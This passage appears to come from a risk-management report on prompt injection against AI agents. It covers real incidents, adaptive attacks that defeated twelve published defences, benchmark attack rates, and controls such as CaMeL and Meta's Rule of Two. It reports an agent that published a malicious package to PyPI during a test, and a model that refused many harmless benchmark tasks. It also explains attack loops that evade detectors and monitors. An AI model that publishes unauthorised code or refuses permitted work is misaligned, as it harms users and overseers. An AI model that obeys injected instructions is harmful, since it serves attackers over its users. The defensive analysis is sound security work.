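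| Release | npm accepted the upload because the token was valid | AWS published the tampered version itself |
| Rollback | Clean version after 8 hours, following a failed attempt to revoke the token | Clean version after 31 hours, with old copies left on users' machines |

A stranger who wants to run code on a company's build machines ordinarily has to submit it, and a careful maintainer reviews it before running it. Cline's agent skipped that review and ran the code in response to an issue title. Rizwan compares the arrangement to "giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to type commands directly into the machine. An employee might also have been fooled, but could at least have asked a colleague about a request for an unfamiliar package in a bug report.

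In the Amazon Q incident, CodeBuild, an ordinary automation tool, ran a stranger's code without anyone's approval. The agent would have been involved only at the last step, on the customer's computer. The user would normally approve risky commands there, but the attacker's settings removed that step. A company can therefore lose control of a coding agent even if nobody plants text in anything the agent reads, because whoever writes the agent's software also decides when the agent needs approval.

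In October 2025 AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that hidden text in a malicious file could make its assistants run certain harmless-sounding search and display commands, such as find and grep, without confirmation. Separately, the security firm Wiz reported in *CodeBreach* a weakness in how other AWS projects decided whose code CodeBuild should build. AWS (2026) says it audited all its open-source repositories and found no sign that anyone else had used the weakness. It also gave CodeBuild customers an approval gate for outsiders' pull requests, which puts a person back at the step where the Amazon Q attack began.

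### Larger incidents later in 2026

The biggest attacks on software releases in the second half of 2026 reached many more projects, mostly through stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that in November the security firm Aikido found an attacker who had access to 4,837 GitHub accounts and had opened test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The attacker's program ran in more than 1,800 of those repositories and sent back passwords and cloud keys. The attacker undid each change within a minute and deleted the logs, but automated publishing still carried the program into public releases of two packages, much as AWS's process had done.

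On 29 October 2026 a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared for about 11 hours in the extension shop of the code editor Cursor. It tried to give an attacker lasting remote access to developers' machines. Cursor's *Security notice* puts the number of affected users at 5,000 at most. Researchers analysed it as a tampered package, a type of attack that doesn't require prompt injection.

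Prompt injection did play a part in an attempt that Forever Security described the same month. Someone had placed a file of instructions in a Downloads folder to get Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious package, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). OWASP kept prompt injection at the top of its list of LLM risks in August 2026, although fairly few incidents had been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The small number of recorded incidents makes Cline a valuable case, but a poor basis for estimating how often such attacks succeed.

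An agent can also make an unauthorised release with no attacker involved. During a test, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model read setup instructions naming a package that didn't exist. It created a malicious package under that name and published it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anyone who gives an agent publishing rights therefore has to consider the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks.

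### Controls for agents that touch software

Credentials for reading code should be separate from credentials for releasing it. Cline had separate tokens for nightly and production releases, but either could publish to all users. Khan recommends a separate product name and publisher account for test versions, so that a stolen test token can't affect the production version. The token in the Amazon Q case should only have been able to read the repository. AWS now advises customers to revoke write permissions unless they are absolutely necessary.

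**Agents that read public text should have no release rights.** This includes indirect routes, such as a cache or build machine shared with a release job. Cline removed caches from every job that handles publishing tokens and scrapped the issue agent. It says any successor will be able to read but not run commands. Khan proposes a milder restriction that would let the agent read files and make the few GitHub requests its job needs. That keeps most of the benefit, because sorting bug reports doesn't require running code. An attacker could still make the agent post a silly public comment, but the company could delete it.

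**Short-lived tokens.** The thief could use Cline's npm token on 17 February because it had not expired. Cline now uses a system in which GitHub confirms the identity of a particular release job and npm issues a credential that lasts only minutes. Such a credential, stolen in early February, would have been useless two weeks later, even with the botched revocation. Plate adds that a company must also switch off publishing through old-style tokens, or a thief can use one of those. Short-lived tokens don't help much against an attacker who is inside the release job while it runs, which is another reason to keep the cache away from that job.

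**Signed releases.** Cline's newer versions carry an attestation, a signed record that links each release to its source code and the job that built it. Users can check it, and a release that suddenly lacks one deserves suspicion. But an attestation only shows where a release came from, and the tampered Amazon Q release did come from AWS. An attestation can also point to the wrong source. Bloom Security found more than 1,500 npm packages that an attacker could take over by registering an abandoned GitHub name. The attacker's release would have carried a valid attestation pointing to the attacker's own repository, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026). GitHub, which owns npm, says it has shipped fixes.

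**Tested rollback.** Withdrawing a version stops new installations but does not remove existing ones. Users of Cline 2.3.0 had to uninstall OpenClaw separately, and Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the tampered Claude Code extension set up its own startup entries on each machine. In the November attacks, the intruder's changes to cloud accounts remained after the owner had replaced every password and key. Rollback also includes revoking tokens. Cline now tests whether the old token still works, which would have exposed the mistake on the first day.

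Customers can protect themselves by waiting before they install updates. The bad Cline version was current for 8 hours, the tampered Claude Code extension was available for 11, and AWS replaced the bad Amazon Q version after 31. A company that held every update for 48 hours would have avoided all three. It would also have received security fixes two days late, so someone needs the authority to waive the wait. The method also relies on other people installing early and noticing the problem. Locking a tool to a reviewed version is stricter than waiting, but in September 2026 the security firm AIR reported that four major coding agents didn't verify that they had loaded the plugin versions their users had locked. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have repaired theirs.

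*Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, assigns this work to the development teams that use the tools, with security specialists setting the standards. This division matches the first two of the three lines described earlier and means a head of engineering would own the risk of a coding agent.

The same controls suit agents that don't write software. The invented manufacturer's procurement agent reads email from strangers and edits the live vendor records, so it combines the two jobs that Cline should have kept apart. The manufacturer could let the agent draft changes to bank details and have a separate program apply them after a clerk approves, using a login the agent can't access. Keeping the old details on file makes the record easy to restore, but a payment is much harder to reverse than a software release, so the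 clerk's approval has to come before the money moves.

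## Attack tests: how likely is a compromise?

In its first risk estimate, the manufacturer guessed that one fraudulent email in ten would fool the procurement agent. A company that wants a better number has to rely on tests in which researchers deliberately attack an AI system. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

The rate of compromise depends on who attacks, how many tries they get, what kind of work the agent does and which safeguards are on. OpenAI's figures for a single model, GPT-6 Astra, range from 0.21% to 8.5%, and both ends of that range can be correct.

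### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences. Most of these had reported attack success rates near zero, but their developers had usually tried only a fixed list of known attacks, or automated attacks that took no account of how the defence worked. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks instead, meaning attacks revised in response to the defence they face. One of these, an automated search, worked roughly like this:

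1. A language model writes several versions of the attack text.
2. The defended system processes each one.
3. A program scores how close each version came to the attacker's goal.
4. The language model rewrites the best versions, and the loop repeats.

Two other automated methods followed a similar loop. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed.

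| Approach | Defences | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for all three |
| Training the model on example attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector that scans the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
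| A hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, and the other ten defenses are relevant to prompt injection. Protection fell steeply where a direct comparison exists. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks for agents, but the search attack reached 96% on the same kind of task. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching held the success rate of known attacks to as little as 1%.

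MELON shows why keeping a defense's design secret gave little protection. It runs the agent's task twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request for a summary. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the outside text, and MELON flags it. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of the design, because it happened to find text that worked only in the real run. Once the attackers knew the design, they aimed for that effect and succeeded 95% of the time.

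On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together broke every one. A company that tests its agent only with an automated scanner could therefore get a clean result and still be vulnerable to a patient human attacker.

These percentages are mostly the share of test scenarios in which an attacker eventually found something that worked, after as much searching as the researchers chose to do. A figure of 95% therefore doesn't mean that 95 emails in every 100 would work. In the tests on detectors, attackers also saw the detector's confidence score after each try, which a fraudster writing to the manufacturer wouldn't. But a fraudster can buy many of the same products and practise on them privately.

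Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. But detectors can also block legitimate work. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a later experiment in which an agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16% of its users' tasks under one type of attack, because the detector threw out whole documents that the agent needed. If the manufacturer's detector discarded every invoice it flagged, an attacker could delay payments without fooling the agent.

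All twelve defences depend on a model or classifier reading text correctly. None uses ordinary code to restrict what the agent can do, which is the protection the NCSC prefers.

### Where the current figures come from

Many of the figures that developers now publish use attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan ran with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of content, such as an email, and had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without mentioning it in its reply to the user.

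Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that work through software tools, like the procurement agent, were the easiest to attack, with a success rate of 4.8% across all the models. The rate was 3.1% for agents that operate a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. The participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, whereas a real attacker would have to find this out. But the rates also leave out harmful actions when the agent's reply revealed the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those didn't count for this reason. A supplier's changed bank account is still a problem for the manufacturer unless somebody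 reads the agent's reply in time.

These models have since been replaced, and the newest ones do much better. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), gives Gray Swan's attacks a success rate of 0.2% on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The same report gives rates of 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts against Astra with safeguards enabled.

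OpenAI also reports 27.0% for the older Sol model within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% in Anthropic's report. One possible reason is that Gray Swan keeps adding attacks, and OpenAI used 1,810 of them from competitions up to April 2026. Whatever the reason, buyers shouldn't compare figures from different companies' reports, even when both name the same tester.

The much lower figure for Astra comes from OpenAI's internal test, where the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so 0.21% succeeded. The 0.21% is the average success rate of a single attack, while the 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks works. OpenAI also wrote the internal attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and trained Astra using the same approach, so a high score is less surprising. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that such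 percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working system.

### A vendor's benchmark and an independent tracker

PromptArmor, which sells services for managing the risk of AI suppliers, publishes a benchmark called *FrontierBreach*. It plants attacks in realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and models them on attacks PromptArmor's researchers have found. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to publish worrying numbers, and it advertises that its attacks succeed more often than anyone else's.

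Gray Swan launched its own public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in late 2026. The company says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But it also works on competitions and new benchmarks with the developers it grades.

In the table below, the Gray Swan figures for Opus 5, Sol and Astra come from the developers' reports and the rest from press coverage of the tracker, including Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. PromptArmor labels its results "k=5", which normally means the attacker gets five attempts.

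| Model | Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach, k=5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% or 27.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 50.0% |

Both tests show the same large differences between models. Google's newest models resist most attacks, while attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, succeed about half the time or more. The Nvidia model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on Gray Swan's tracker, at 94.3%. The tests rank the most resistant models differently. Opus 5 has the lowest rate in one column and four times Carbon's rate in the other, although the second test apparently allows fewer attempts.

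Small differences in FrontierBreach scores mean little. PromptArmor gives Carbon's 2.4% a margin of error of 2.2 points either way, which suggests roughly 200 test cases, so the score may rest on about five successful attacks. PromptArmor also describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Carbon, but Gray Swan now has some too.

A company can use these tests to rule out the weakest models, but it would need to test its own agent to choose among the strongest, because the same model behaves differently in different jobs. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer screen with extended reasoning switched on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's safeguards reduced the last figure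 only to 57.1%.

Safeguards made far more difference for a browser agent running the later Opus 4.8. According to VentureBeat, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's claim that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Those safeguards are part of Anthropic's products. If the manufacturer's supplier builds on the bare model, the manufacturer's risk may be closer to the rate without safeguards, so the contract should say which protections are running.

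### Attacks outside the laboratory

Tests measure how often attacks succeed when someone attacks. They say nothing about how often anyone does.

In early 2026, Google researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion public web pages a month, for text matching known prompt injections. They then used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches, as SecurityWeek describes. Most of what they found looked like pranks or experiments by individual website owners. Some pages tried to make a visitor's AI assistant delete the files on the visitor's computer, but Google considered this simple attempt unlikely to work, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. The researchers saw little of the sophistication found in published research.

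They also saw malicious injections rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is a fast increase for three months, but the starting point seems to have been small.

The method misses a good deal. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login. A search for known wording would probably not have caught the EchoLeak email, because it read like an ordinary request to its recipient. The procurement agent reads email, which no public archive collects, so the manufacturer's best source is its own mail. A security analyst could search a year of supplier messages for instructions aimed at an AI system and get a rough count of the obvious attempts.

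Forcepoint, a security company, reported real injections on web pages in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, an academic study by Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), examines how common such injections are and what their writers want.

There is less evidence that criminals are building tools specifically for prompt injection, though they are certainly automating other attacks on AI software. In March 2026 a tampered version of LiteLLM, a component that many agents use to connect to language models, was available for three hours on PyPI, the Python package registry. Developers downloaded it nearly 47,000 times, and it carried an autonomous attack program called hackerbot-claw, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures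 in production* (2026). This was a poisoned package, like the unauthorised Cline release, and the attack didn't depend on an agent reading anything. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, does see attackers getting better at prompt injection, and warns of long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

The small number of public incidents is weak evidence of safety. An agent that has followed hidden instructions often gives no sign of it in its reply, and a company that pays a fraudster after an agent changed a payee's bank details may record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud. Still, most of the attacks researchers have caught are crude, and detectors and current models handle crude attacks best.

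### The claims of 340% and 73%

Board papers and sales presentations often include two more alarming numbers. UD (2026), a Hong Kong technology company, writes that "OWASP's 2026 data" shows attacks rose by 340% and appeared in 73% of the AI deployments that auditors assessed. The attribution sounds plausible because OWASP does rank prompt injection first on its own list.

A search found no OWASP page with either figure, although it could have missed something in OWASP's longer reports. Other websites attribute the figures to different sources. Astra Bastion's *State of AI Security 2026*, a white paper from a security vendor, presents the 340% rise as its own finding, from an analysis of more than 10,000 incidents. AI for Orgs' *Top 10 AI Security Threats* credits the 73% to a report by the network company Cisco. It also describes 73% of deployments as vulnerable, whereas UD reports that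 attacks appeared in 73% of them. Calling a deployment vulnerable is a much weaker claim, since all 13 models in the Gray Swan competition were vulnerable to at least one attacker.

OWASP's August 2026 list ranks prompt injection first, although few incidents have been recorded. According to SC Media, practitioners rank it highly because of the effort they put into preventing it.

A third number has a clear source, but it counts reported flaws rather than attacks. Prompt-injection findings on HackerOne, a platform through which security researchers report flaws to companies, rose by 540% in a year. Witts (2025), in *HackerOne*, presents this as a sign that attacks are surging, but the total goes up when more companies invite researchers to test AI products.

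The manufacturer should leave the 340% and 73% figures out of its risk register because neither would help with the estimate, even if true. A 340% rise from an unknown starting point doesn't give a number of attacks, and the 73% figure doesn't help because the manufacturer already knows that its agent is vulnerable.

### A likelihood for the procurement agent

Suppose fraudsters send the procurement agent 50 emails a year with hidden instructions, and each has a 1% chance of making the agent obey. Both figures are invented, but the 1% is plausible. Anthropic once reported about that rate for its browser agent against an adaptive attacker and called it a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

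Each email has a 0.99 chance of failing. If the emails are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one compromise in the year is about 39%.

A compromise doesn't always end in a loss. A clerk may phone the supplier before the money moves, or the payment limit may stop it. If one compromise in ten gets past these other controls, the chance that a given email leads to a harmful action is 0.1%, and the yearly chance is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. (Taking a tenth of 39% gives 3.9%, which is slightly too low because some years contain more than one compromise.)

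| Chance that one email works | At least one compromise a year | At least one harmful action a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2%, as for Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 39% | 5% |
| 3.1%, as for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test | 79% | 14% |

At £150,000 per successful fraud, the middle row gives an average loss of £7,500 a year, within the board's limit of £25,000. The average is a poor guide here, because the company loses nothing in about 19 years out of 20 and at least £150,000 in the remaining year.

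The last column also depends on the type of harm. Gray Swan counts an attack as successful only if the agent takes the harmful action in the simulation, so "one in ten" describes only the manufacturer's own checks after that point. There are several such checks on a payment, but there may be none if the agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to another, and 39% is then the relevant number.

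### Why the formula is doubtful

The formula assumes that each email succeeds or fails independently of the others and that the probability of success never changes. Developers publish enough figures to check the first assumption by comparing the success rate predicted from single attempts with the rate measured after many attempts. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Sol and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's report.

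| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Test found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk every time because the single-attempt rate is an average over many scenarios, including some where attacks almost always succeed and others where they almost never do. Repeated attempts soon break the weak scenarios, and after that most further attempts are made on scenarios that are very unlikely to break.

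Attackers also reuse their own and each other's attacks. In the Gray Swan competition, one participant's family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Automated attack tools repeat themselves in much the same way. Researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH compared two such tools in an experiment described by Help Net Security. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but a model retrained on the larger collection was easier to hijack in three of four tests than one retrained on the smaller, probably because much of the larger collection repeated the same few tricks in new words. The tests were small (in one, 19 of 40 tasks were hijacked, against 11), but a vendor who says that its agent has survived thousands of attacks should be able to say how many different techniques those attacks used.

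Suppose there is a 90% chance that this year's fraudsters have nothing that works on the manufacturer's agent, and a 10% chance that they share a trick that works one time in ten. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one compromise is only about 10%, not the 39% calculated by treating each email as independent. In the bad year, though, about five emails get through instead of one, possibly before anyone has noticed the first. Assuming independence can therefore overstate how often compromises happen and understate how severe they are.

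Assuming a fixed success rate usually understates the risk. In the same experiment, only half a percent of ready-made attacks succeeded against the researchers' own hardened agents, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries broke into up to 10% of the known weak spots. If the fraudsters targeting the manufacturer succeed with 1% of their first 25 emails and, after learning from those, with 5% of the next 25, the chance of at least one compromise rises to 78%.

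Attackers may also develop their methods on a stronger model than the one they target. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. NIST, the US standards agency whose AI centre helped analyse the results, notes that attacks on the weaker models didn't transfer to stronger ones in the same way.

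However, the success rate per attempt stayed roughly constant for most models throughout the competition, so learning by hundreds of participants didn't raise it much. The competition lasted only a few weeks, though, and a fraudster who has found a profitable target can keep trying for longer.

The rate also changes when the supplier changes the model. Moving the procurement agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would have cut the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks by about two-thirds, while moving it to a cheaper model to save money could multiply the rate. The manufacturer might not hear of either change. The risk entry should therefore give a range for the probability of at least one compromise in the year, perhaps 10% to 80%, along with the name of the model and the date of the test, and someone should revise it whenever the supplier changes the model. Insurers also use such tests, so the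 date matters to them too.

The manufacturer has almost no say over how many fraudsters write to it, and its supplier mostly determines how often they fool the model. The manufacturer controls the third input, the share of compromises that lead to a harmful action. If better checks cut that share from one in ten to one in a hundred, the yearly chance of a harmful action falls from about 5% to 0.5%, and it stays below 5% even if the model becomes five times easier to fool.

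## CaMeL and the Rule of Two: controls placed outside the model

A company can limit what an agent is able to do after an attacker fools it. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, does this by keeping untrusted content away from the model that decides which tools to use. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from the same year, is a much simpler rule about which abilities to combine in one agent. Both assume that a model will sometimes obey an attacker, since filters and training have done badly against attackers who adapt.

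### How CaMeL works

The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Suppose a clerk at the manufacturer types: "Read the latest email from Hartley Castings, find the invoice it asks about, and reply with the payment date." CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and a description of each tool, but not the email. It writes a short program, in a restricted version of the programming language Python, that sets out every step.
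2. An interpreter, an ordinary program that executes code, runs the plan. It fetches the email and stores it under a name. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. To find the invoice number, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the email inherits the email's tags.
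5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of ordinary code that looks at the call, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses it.

If the email also contains an instruction to change Hartley's bank account, the quarantined model may well try to follow it. But the model can only return an invoice number, and the plan has no step that edits vendor records.

Simon Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a flaw that the DeepMind team found in his version. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who has altered the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The plan runs as written, but the document goes to the attacker. To catch this, CaMeL's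 tags let the policy for sending email require an address from a trusted source, such as the company's contact list, and otherwise ask the user.

The quarantined model's job is easy enough for a small model running on the manufacturer's own computers. The manufacturer could then use an outside provider's model for planning without sending that provider any supplier's email.

### What the fixed plan guarantees

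*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity. This means the agent's tool calls and their order stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted content can influence which of the plan's branches the program takes, but can't add new ones.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that an injection can still make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses the wrong answer. In the Hartley example, the agent might quote the payment date for the wrong invoice. This matters far more when the plan itself includes a dangerous step. If the clerk asks the agent to update the bank details using Hartley's latest email, a fraudster needs only a plausible message with a false account number, not hidden instructions, because the update is a permitted action. A policy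 that refuses account numbers taken from email would stop the fraud, but it would also stop genuine changes, so a person has to check each one.

Text drafted by the quarantined model is another gap. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that an attacker may get the model to include confidential data in a reply, or a new injection aimed at the user's colleagues.

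The tags can also miss a leak. Suppose the quarantined model compares a supplier's quote with the manufacturer's secret price ceiling, and the plan then sends one of two standard replies, "accepted" or "declined". Neither reply contains the ceiling, so tags that follow only the data let both through. A supplier can plant text that makes the answer depend on the ceiling alone, such as whether it exceeds £500. Each reply then reveals one yes-or-no fact, and ten replies can identify one price out of 1,000. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that tags that ignore the plan's branches allow this kind of leak. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that CaMeL's own interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind.

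Nobody types a request when a supplier's email reaches the procurement agent, so the trusted request has to be a standing one, such as "sort each new email into one of five kinds and follow the procedure for that kind". Senders can then choose which procedure the agent follows by what they write. The guarantee still holds, but the most dangerous procedure a sender can trigger limits how much it protects the company.

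### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models. (Ilia Shumailov worked on both papers.) They adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents, in which a coordinator hands parts of each task to specialists, and ran 949 attacked tasks per model in each set-up. They also measured how many tasks the agents completed without an attack, both on this benchmark and on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment.

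| Model | Attack success rate, without and with CaMeL | Office tasks completed, without and with | Equipment tasks completed, without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0%, 0.0% | 87%, 73% | 88%, 82% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5%, 0.0% | 91%, 84% | 88%, 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1%, 0.5% | 78%, 38% | 81%, 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6%, 0.4% | 76%, 42% | 76%, 55% |

Fable refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack test, and its office figures leave those tasks out. With the refusals counted, it completed 69% without CaMeL and 54% with it.

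CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but GPT-5.5 had stopped them all without it. On this benchmark, a company using GPT-5.5 would lose 13 points on office tasks by adding CaMeL and gain no measurable security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark uses ready-made attacks, not adaptive ones. Rewording an attack might get it past a resistant model but not past CaMeL's fixed plan, an advantage this benchmark can't measure.

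Stronger models lose less on average, though not consistently. Fable lost 21 points on the equipment tasks and 7 on the office tasks, while GPT-5.5 lost 5 and 13. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 11 points, so a company would learn more from a trial on its own tasks. It should also expect a larger loss than the table shows, because the researchers ran CaMeL with no tool-call policies, and each policy that refuses a call or waits for a person's approval adds to the loss.

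Most of the failures happened because the planning model writes its plan before seeing any of the tools' results. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected reply can decide to look something else up, whereas CaMeL can only follow paths the planning model foresaw. In other failures, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the plan continued as if it had the right data. The planning model also has to know in advance exactly what form each tool's results will take, so the researchers had to add this to every tool's description. This only has to be done once, but it would be tedious for a company with hundreds of tools.

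All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL exploited the handoff of work from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a coordinator agent fetched a summary of job applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction. It pasted the summary into a message asking a notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and planned an extra email to an outside address, even though both agents had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded after that, but GPT-5.5's office score fell further, to 66%, and GPT-4.1's to 25%. The manufacturer would face the same problem if its procurement agent wrote instructions for a separate payment agent.

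Another improvement checks the plan before it runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, turn each plan into a map of all the paths it could take and use a model checker, software that tests whether a rule holds on every one. One of their rules concerns payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "on every path, at every step", so the rule forbids any payment in the plan whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted content. If the plan breaks the rule, the planning model receives the offending path and tries again before any tool has run. The checker handles loops conservatively, so it rejects some safe plans. Checks that depend on actual values can only happen when the plan runs.

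*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a related design that also tracks where data came from, and reports a modest drop in completed tasks.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most companies buy their agents and can't rebuild them around an interpreter, but they can still decide what to connect to them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. EchoLeak depended on all three. Vendors usually respond to such vulnerabilities by closing the route by which data could leave, but Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless, because loading an image or showing a link can be enough. A company can also create this combination itself by connecting tools from several suppliers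 to one agent, and then no single vendor can fix it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (alter something in another system) or communicate externally.

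If a task needs all three without a fresh session, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. In Meta's example, a spam message tells an email assistant to forward its owner's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has read the draft. An agent may also change which two it has partway through a task. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems.

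The trifecta covers only data theft, whereas the Rule of Two also covers changes such as a new bank account in a vendor record. Willison welcomed this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but he soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted inputs and changing state as safe. He argued that this pair can do harm with no private data involved.

Cline's issue agent supports him. A reviewer could have approved it as an A and C agent because it had no direct access to the publishing tokens. A defender of the rule would reply that the shared cache made it a B agent too, but the reviewer would have had to discover that.

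Applying the rule session by session also protects less than it appears to when an agent has memory, because a poisoned note can cause harm in a later session that satisfies the rule. To close this gap, a company has to treat notes derived from email as untrusted input whenever the agent loads them.

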